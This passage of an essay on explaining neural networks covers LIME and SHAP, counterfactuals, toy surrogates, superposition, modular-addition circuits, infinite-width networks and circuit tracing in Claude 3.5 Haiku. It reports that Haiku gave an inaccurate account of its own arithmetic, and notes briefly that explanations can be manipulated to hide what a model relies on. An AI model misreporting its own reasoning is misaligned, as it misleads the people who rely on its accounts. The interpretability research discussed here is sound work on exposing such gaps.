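Fleisher acknowledges that LIME may by design leave out factors that would matter if they changed enough. But then a factor missing from the explanation could be either irrelevant to the network's decision or relevant only if it changed enough, and the user has to know which. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features matter most, and that successful uses may so far be rare. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to explaining a network with a surrogate.

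### Separating idealization from deception

Emily Sullivan, who argued together with Khalifa that idealizations add only convenience, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not the problem. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, so they later removed the assumption. The assumption was bad because it distorted what people were using the model to find out.

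Sullivan's framework therefore starts with the purpose of an explanation. Researchers should then say what kind of idealization they are using and what justifies it, turn its ideals into rules they can test, and check that users understand the limits of what they see. As a working hypothesis, she supposes that LIME and SHAP aim at the kind of idealization Strevens describes, which distorts only what makes no difference. She considers three rules for testing whether they succeed:

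- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same output as the network for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with more than some chosen probability.

LIME and SHAP fail the map requirement. Sullivan cites tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. But this is a strange requirement for a local explanation. The linear model fitted at (3, 1) matches the multiplication only where x1 is 3 or x2 is 1, and it was never meant to do more. Rudin's example shows that even a perfect match would not prove that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the network.

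Elimination comes closer to what users want to know. It covers every combination of the supposedly irrelevant inputs, so it would catch two words whose effects cancel, since removing just one would change the decision. Checking every combination takes a lot of computation, because 20 words have more than a million. Researchers also have to decide what counts as removal. At (3, 1), replacing x1 with 0 changes the output, but replacing it with an average value does not if that average is 3.

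Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination as she defines it. She suspects that LIME and SHAP would often fail, partly because small changes to an input can produce very different explanations. People can also manipulate such explanations to hide what a model relies on. Probabilistic versions are easier to satisfy, but she thinks even 80% may be too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision. An engineer looking for faults might accept less.

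She concludes that these methods often fail, and makes clear that she is judging published evidence by a standard she chose. Her conclusion is still a serious criticism of Fleisher's defence, which shows what LIME is meant to do but not how often it succeeds.

Counterfactual explanations avoid some of these problems. They describe a change that would have reversed a decision, for example that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed less. The software finds such changes by running the network, so they correctly describe what the network would do. But it has to choose among many of them. Suppose a bank approves a loan when x1 × x2 is at least 4. An applicant at (3, 1) could succeed by raising x1 to 4 or x2 to about 1.33. Software that looks for the smallest change will report only the change to x2, even if the applicant cannot change x2.

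Sullivan finds that people often confuse explaining a decision with advising the applicant. An applicant who asks why the bank refused needs the most important reason, which might be their gender, while one who asks what to do next needs something they can change. Good advice may therefore leave out the main cause of the decision, which does no harm unless the bank presents the advice as the reason. The advice also has to work in practice. Changing jobs may raise an applicant's income, but it also means they will have spent less time in their current job, which may count against them.

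One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several explanations together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond. This could work well for the multiplication. The local weights are (1, 3) at (3, 1), (3, 1) at (1, 3) and (5, 2) at (2, 5), and someone who compared them might notice that each input's weight equals the other input's value. Sullivan warns that researchers still need a way to combine conflicting explanations, and that several at once may confuse ordinary users.

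### Small models of the whole system

Páez, whose practical approach to explanation resembles de Regt's, thinks people need an overview before local explanations can help them. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez recommends small decision trees and short lists of rules that describe a whole system.

One of Páez's examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, which combines many trees. The forest classified patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The small tree was less accurate than the forest, but people answered more questions correctly with it than with a list of rules, such as which groups were at risk. Páez requires a toy surrogate both to approximate the original system reasonably well and to pass tests with users. Researchers often skip the user tests. He cites a survey that found user studies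 in only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations.

Páez denies that these surrogates are idealizations of the kind Strevens describes, because different trees may fit a system equally well while using different features. He thinks no known truth would make one of them correct, so their value has to come from what they help people do.

But researchers can settle many of these disagreements by testing the system itself. If one tree uses cholesterol and another uses blood pressure, they can change one measurement while holding the other fixed and see whether the system's answer changes. When several trees fit the outputs equally well, researchers need a stronger test than fit, but they have no reason to stop asking which tree is closer to the truth.

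Some of Páez's other examples are not surrogates in the usual sense. Jung and colleagues made a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and it did as well as random forests using 64 features, but they fitted it to court records rather than to the forests' outputs. Its success is a good reason to use the checklist, as Rudin would recommend, but doesn't show much about how a forest reaches its decisions.

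### From the network to the world

Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide how to change their habits, since it shows that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking can change their classification. He acknowledges that the tree does not provide the causal knowledge needed to make such advice reliable. A change that improves a patient's classification might not improve their health.

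*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines how scientists often train a network to predict a phenomenon, explain the network with a method such as SHAP, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. On a strong reading, they have learned how the phenomenon actually works, while on a weak reading they have learned how it might work and have a hypothesis to investigate.

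Oh and Jin argue that an accurate network and a faithful explanation are not enough to support the strong reading. They describe networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays, partly by using the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers, and swapping the markers between images confirmed this. But radiologists needed to know where the images came from and what the disease looks like to see that the markers had nothing to do with the disease. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

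Oh and Jin argue that even the weak reading needs support from outside the network, because an explanation lists useful clues and accidents of the data in the same way. This seems right, though scientists can reasonably take a feature seriously enough to test it before they have much other evidence.

Oh and Jin also consider a network that predicts a phenomenon perfectly but works by different steps. The multiplication provides a simple case, because x1 × x2 always equals

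((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. At (3, 1), for example, this is (16 − 4)/4, or 3. A program that multiplies x by y and one that uses this formula will agree on every input. Given the same samples, LIME will produce the same linear model for both, and any other method that relies only on inputs and outputs will also give both the same explanation. To tell the programs apart, somebody has to look at the steps each one takes between input and output.

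## Toy networks and infinitely wide networks

A person can trace every step of a small program, but a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token it produces. Researchers therefore also study networks with no practical use, such as tiny ones trained on artificial tasks and imaginary ones with infinitely many neurons. They are closer to Spence's labour market, which he built to isolate one effect, than to a surrogate, which is fitted to a particular target. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give one reason to expect these networks to help. If similar features and mechanisms turn up in many different networks, a hypothesis known as universality, people may be able to apply what they learn from a toy network to a large one.

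### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what any one of them represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines a possible reason, which is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network gives each feature one of these slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature then looks like a faint trace of others. This interference does little harm if features are seldom active together.

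Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made artificial data in which they chose the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers that give the strengths of n features. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, h, and then tries to recover it:

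h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the directions of the features, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The numbers in b shift each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, summed over inputs and features, where I is the importance of a feature:

L = Σ Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The smallest example has two features and one hidden number. If W = (1, −1) and b is zero, then h is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The last column of the table assumes that each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the other.

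| Active features | Example input | h | Output | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 90.25% |
| Only the first | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 4.75% |
| Only the second | (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | (0, 0.3) | 4.75% |
| Both | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25% |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone. When both are active, they partly cancel, and the result is the same as if only the first were active, with a value of 0.5. This happens in only one input in 400. If the network instead used its one dimension for the first feature and ignored the second, it would make an error on 5% of inputs.

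Suppose the two features are equally important, b is zero, and each feature is active with probability p. The average loss is then p/3 if the network ignores one feature and p²/3 if it uses superposition. When p is 5%, superposition reduces the loss by a factor of 20. When both features are always active, superposition has no advantage, and a network that ignores the second feature can achieve a lower loss by always outputting that feature's average.

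The result depends on ReLU. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce (0.8, −0.8). Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from superposition. They also trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, arranged in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

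The false assumption is that the network receives a list of separate, ready-made features and only has to reproduce it. Elhage and colleagues think it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition to carry over, as well as the mix of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several, but they are much less sure about the pentagons. As evidence, they mention that InceptionV1 has more neurons that respond to several features in its later layers, which detect rarer things such as floppy ears. This fits the toy model but only weakly confirms it, because they set out to explain such neurons in the first place.

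Other researchers repeated the experiments, and their comments appear with the paper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the main results but found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different when other functions replaced ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features exactly and found a further solution, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the network does not distinguish between the features. By Gibbard and Varian's standard, the conclusion that superposition exists is fairly robust, but conclusions about the exact conditions for it are not.

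*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial superposition, in which some features overlap and the network drops others, from full superposition, in which the network represents them all. So finding overlapping directions in a network would not show that it represents every feature of its input.

### Does superposition explain why wider models do better?

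A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls steadily as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used almost the same toy model to explain this, with features that occur at different frequencies. They varied the width m, the number of dimensions available. The network represented only the most common features when superposition was weak, and its loss depended on how often the others occurred. With strong superposition, it represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps between their representations.

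Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among ν directions of unit length in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of at least

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))

If ν is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m. For 50,000 directions, it is about 0.00098 when m is 1,000 and about 0.00048 when m is 2,000. Doubling the width should therefore roughly halve the loss, unless a few features are so common that the rare ones are packed badly.

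Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a constant, part of which reflects the unpredictability of language, the loss fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width removed about 47% of the remaining loss, close to the toy model's prediction of 50%.

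This is better evidence than the mixed neurons, because Elhage and colleagues did not design the toy model to predict how the loss depends on width. But the toy model has no transformer layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those layers also contribute to the loss in real models. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, so an exponent near 1 supports the explanation only if the loss from the layers falls at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues find this plausible but cannot derive it. They also cite a different toy model that predicts the same 1/m scaling because many parameters perform the same task noisily and their errors average out.

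Rice's point that a model and its target can show the same pattern for different reasons applies here. The measured overlaps support superposition more directly than the exponent does, but they concern tokens at the network's output. They provide little evidence about the more abstract features in its middle layers, which researchers try to extract with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### Addition on a circle

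In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. It has become a standard task for toy networks because people know the right answers and can test every input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 equals 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorized these, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

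They worked out that the network turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding them gives 390, which is a full turn and 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The network does the same with angles wa and wb, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It holds the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

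It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

One value of k would not be enough in practice. When k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, because 8 steps make nearly a full turn. The network mainly uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these had equal weight, the correct answer's scores would add up to 5, and those of the answer that is wrong by 8 would add up to about 1.4.

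Nanda and colleagues found regular waves at these frequencies throughout the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and its loss was about a fifth of the network's.

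This is strong evidence that the network uses the five waves to add. However, the simplified account adds better than the network it describes, so how well it adds can't show how closely it matches the network. The 5% of variation it leaves out is also part of what the network computes, even if it only makes the addition worse.

### Two algorithms for one task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to such a network can make it learn a different method. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention that stayed the same for every input. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention added angles as Nanda and colleagues describe, a method now called the Clock algorithm.

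The other network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 10 and 3, 7 and 6, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The network can find the answer by identifying the line. But if the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums but the same midpoint. The scores for an answer c are

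Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The table applies both formulas to a 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

A Pizza network makes up for this weakness by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues' network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three.

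The wrong account, Clock, fitted this network quite well. For a single isolated circle, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the Pizza network's outputs, and the Pizza formula explained about 99%. Someone who didn't know about Pizza could have concluded from the circles and the 75% that the network used Clock. The network's lower confidence in its answer when the numbers were far apart distinguished the two, because only Pizza predicts it.

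Whether the two networks use different algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders after several divisions. There are similar disputes about networks trained on other mathematical groups. The shared description may be correct, but it leaves out which pairs of numbers are difficult for each network, so an engineer who needs to predict mistakes would want the more detailed description.

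A poor choice of terms can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because the researchers analysed the networks with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Labelling the numbers by these exponents turns multiplication into addition, and with these labels the networks turn out to use only a few frequencies.

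### From toy sums to language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use circles to add numbers below 100, even though ordinary addition never starts again from zero. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. For 47 + 38, the digits 7 and 8 add up to one full turn and 5 more, so the answer ends in 5.

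To check whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the right one. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. The real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so these models probably represent more about a number than the helix captures.

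Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, middle layers turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers compute the answer from it. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. Their evidence for circles and the sequence of stages is therefore much better than their evidence for Clock. They say that Clock may be one of several methods, and that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

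Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models and concluded that they add using a collection of rules of thumb that particular neurons carry out. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats whether models use an algorithm or such rules as a long-standing question and cites work on both sides.

Questions about months and hours come closest to the toy task, since October plus five months is a sum modulo 12. A toy network computes such a sum in one step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B takes two steps. It first adds 10 and 5 to get 15, then converts 15 into March. A prediction based on the toy networks would be right that a language model uses periodic representations, but wrong about the algorithm, even for modular addition, the task the toy networks were trained on. This makes sense because a toy network learns only addition with one modulus, whereas a language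 model can reuse its general method of adding. The result covers only one model and three kinds of cycle (hours, days and months).

Periodic patterns alone are also weak evidence about how a model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such patterns are universal in language models' representations of numbers, but that a simple linear rule can separate the numbers into groups only with certain choices of training data, architecture, tokens and training method. Two models can therefore show the same patterns and still differ in what later layers can easily extract from them.

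The picture of numbers as waves has at least helped researchers explain mistakes. In *Close enough?* (2026), Štefánik and colleagues report that they could predict how accurately a model does arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer follows the expected waves. Wen and colleagues attribute the common off-by-one error in long sums to noise that pushes a carried digit over a boundary. Because these accounts predict which answers will be wrong, researchers can test them in ways that they can't test a description of a circle.

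### Infinitely many neurons

A different kind of unrealistic network has infinitely many neurons in each layer. In an ordinary network, training on one example changes weights that affect every other example too. Suppose that the network outputs f(x') for a training input x' when the correct output is y. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on this error. For a small step of size η, the output for some other input x then changes by about

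−η(f(x') − y)K(x, x')

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x') measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. It is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on f(x) times its effect on f(x').

Normally K changes as the weights change, so people have to train the network to find out what it will do. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that if the layers become infinitely wide and the weights are scaled in a particular way, K stays the same throughout training. People can then calculate the trained network's outputs without training it. If there is one training example and the outputs start at zero, the final output is

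f(x) = y × K(x, x')/K(x', x')

For example, if y is 6, K(x', x') is 2 and K(x, x') is 1, the trained network will output 3 for x. With more training examples, the calculation requires solving a set of linear equations, but the method is the same.

The scaling that makes this possible also prevents the network from learning features. Suppose a network adds up the activations of N hidden neurons and divides the total by √N. To raise the output by 1, training could raise every activation by the same amount, δ. This requires Nδ/√N = 1, so δ = 1/√N. Each activation changes by 0.1 with 100 neurons and by 0.01 with 10,000. In the limit of infinite width, the output still changes by 1 but no individual activation changes, so the hidden layers keep the features they had when their weights were random.

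Like the biologists' infinite population, the infinite network sets to zero a quantity that shrinks as N grows. It is useful for working out how quickly a very wide network will fit its data. But it cannot explain how the network that adds modulo 113 learned to place numbers on circles, because in this limit the network's representation of each number would stay at its random starting point.

Even the conclusion that infinitely wide networks learn no features is not robust, because it depends on how the network is scaled as well as on its width. If the network divides by N instead of √N, then Nδ/N must equal 1, so every neuron has to change by 1 no matter how many there are. Theorists have studied limits with this scaling, in which infinitely wide networks do learn features.

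Real language models clearly do learn features. A random set of weights contains no circle that repeats every 10, so the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied must have learned theirs in training. Scaling results are weaker evidence than these circles that this limit misses something important about language models. Liu and colleagues report that methods based on a fixed kernel predict a loss that falls as 1/m to the power α − 1, where α describes how quickly the importance of features declines. They measured an α close to 1 for token frequencies. If the kernel's α were also close to 1, making a model wider would hardly help, yet the language models' loss fell roughly as 1/m. But the kernel's α may differ from that of the tokens, and another theory of very wide networks also predicts 1/m for a fixed amount of data.

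## Replacement models of large language models

Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy data, so they could see how the network represented each one. Nobody chose the features of a language model, so researchers have to recover them from its activations. Some then build a replacement model, which replaces parts that people can't interpret with parts that they can. A surrogate such as LIME's only has to reproduce a network's outputs, but a replacement model also has to reproduce what happens inside the network.

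### Splitting an activation into features

In superposition, a network's activations mix several overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to separate them. It takes a list of activations, h, from one place in the network and carries out two steps:

a = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + c

The encoder E turns h into a much longer list, a, in which nearly every number is zero. Each number in a gives the strength of one feature. The decoder D multiplies the strength of each active feature by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get ĥ, a copy of h. The numbers in b and c only shift the results. With directions of a fixed length, training minimizes

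|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ aᵢ

The squared difference penalizes a bad copy, and λ sets the penalty on feature strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features. The copy is never perfect, so researchers keep what it misses as an error term, e = h − ĥ.

Suppose h has only two numbers, (2.8, 4.15), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). If the encoder uses the same directions and b and c are zero, it computes 5, −0.25 and −2.8 for the three features. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only the first feature is active. The copy is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), and the error, h minus the copy, is (−0.2, 0.15).

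Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". They call it a feature because they hope it stands for one property of the text, but training does not guarantee that it does.

An autoencoder shows what an activation contains but not how the network produced it. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A transcoder has the same two steps as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. An autoencoder might find "Texas" in the output, while a transcoder can also show which properties of the input activated it.

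### A replacement corrected for one prompt

At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₙ is the list of activations that the features of layer n read, then

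aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it is above a threshold. The predicted output of layer n's MLP is ŷₙ, and D₁ₙa₁ is the contribution of layer 1's features to that prediction. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

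When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to any particular prediction.

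The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer, and add it back as a constant. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each token, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.

On that prompt, the corrected model gives the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, which makes the error term 2. If a change earlier in the network lowers the MLP's output to 4 and the transcoder's prediction to 3, the corrected model still adds 2 and gives 5 instead of 4. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but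 differs from it elsewhere.

With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature's input add up. For example, if the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to the "say Austin" feature, it adds 3 to the input of "say Austin". An attribution graph shows these contributions as lines between nodes. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. No lines lead into an error term, because nothing in the replacement model explains it.

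Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Software estimates how much each node influences the answer along every path and removes the weakest nodes, then the weakest lines. The table shows the effect of this pruning on the graph for a prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

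| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with a handful of boxes. This is the simplest version, and the one most people will read. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, since the diagrams often omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one indicating that the prompt is about maths.

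### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it produced the answer, 95. Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, their exact values and their rough sizes. Attention heads carry this information to the equals sign, where it follows several paths at once.

One path computes the last digit of the sum. The features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding numbers with those endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path computes the sum's rough size. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. Together, the paths favour 95 because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

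The features that respond to a pair of inputs work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is above a threshold. For a feature meant to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers, the total for 1 + 4 plus the total for 2 + 3 must equal the total for 1 + 3 plus the total for 2 + 4, because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. No feature can detect a sum in one step without such errors, so the model needs the addition-table features as an intermediate step.

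To test the graph, the researchers changed groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each to the negative of its original strength. When they did this to "ends in 6", the features for the last digit of the sum weakened, those for its size hardly changed, and Haiku answered 98, whose last digit is what adding 9 to 9 would give. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given a final 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these particular digits. The evidence supports the separation between the two paths better than it supports any account of what the model does when one of them fails.

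In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the feature for the same table entry is also active outside arithmetic problems, when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the original sum, because they found the feature in one setting and correctly predicted its effect in a very different one.

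Haiku's account of how it did the sum was wrong. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, as schools teach. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. A language model learns to describe addition from people's descriptions, separately from learning to do it.

### What the interventions test

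Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that Haiku first activates features for Texas, although there is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this change if Haiku went straight from Dallas to Austin.

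Such experiments are weaker tests of a graph than they seem. If the graph has a line from feature A to feature B, changing A will nearly always change B, because both the line and the experiment use the same fixed connection. The test is demanding only when it checks the graph's predictions about effects further on, on a third feature or the answer. Researchers also choose the layers in which their intervention works best, and they often have to push features well below zero to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

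In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time, and the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement also responded much like the original, but the similarity was much weaker after many layers. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe in a joint report.

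Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they think they have found only a small fraction of what the model does. This figure is an informal estimate of how often the researchers felt they had learned something. Given what Ylikoski says about the feeling of understanding, the share of graphs that would pass a strict test could be lower.

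### Are features really directions?

Circuit tracing depends on four simplifying assumptions: features are directions, only a few of them matter at a time, attention stays fixed, and people's labels fit the features. Some researchers believe that features are directions, at least approximately. The other three assumptions are more clearly idealizations, and Ameisen and colleagues give examples of each one failing.

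The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found are hard to reconcile with the idea that each feature is one direction. A position on a circle takes two numbers to specify, so a single direction cannot represent the last digit of a number. A transcoder has to cover the circle with separate features, such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 7", and this list of features does not show that 6 and 7 are neighbours. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied other language models, but Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions of addition are broadly compatible. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, but they also found features for sums beginning with 9 or 95, which do not fit a description in terms of waves.

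The number of features an autoencoder finds also depends on how many it has room for. A larger one may split a single feature into several more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Someone who switched off one "say 'during'" feature and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the word in advance.

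In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether features stop splitting once they are small enough. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found, and it broke many of those directions down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Some features of a large autoencoder also carried information that a smaller one had missed. The researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units, meaning a complete set whose units cannot be divided further.

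Williams and colleagues reply that splitting is a problem only if we assume a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and choose between them based on what they want to explain. By this standard, researchers should judge a set of features by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

This addresses splitting well, but not the related problem of absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a network adds a direction u to its activations for any American city and also adds a direction v for New York, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder could represent New York with two features, "American city" and "New York", each with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. But if the "New York" feature instead has the direction of u + v, it can reproduce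 the activation perfectly on its own with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

Training therefore favours the version in which the feature that appears to represent "American city" is inactive on New York. Ameisen and colleagues mention a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles" as an example of what can result. The label "American city" is then wrong at every level of description. A researcher who removed the feature and saw no effect on sentences about New York would conclude that the network doesn't use the fact that New York is American, although in this example it does.

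### What the graph leaves out

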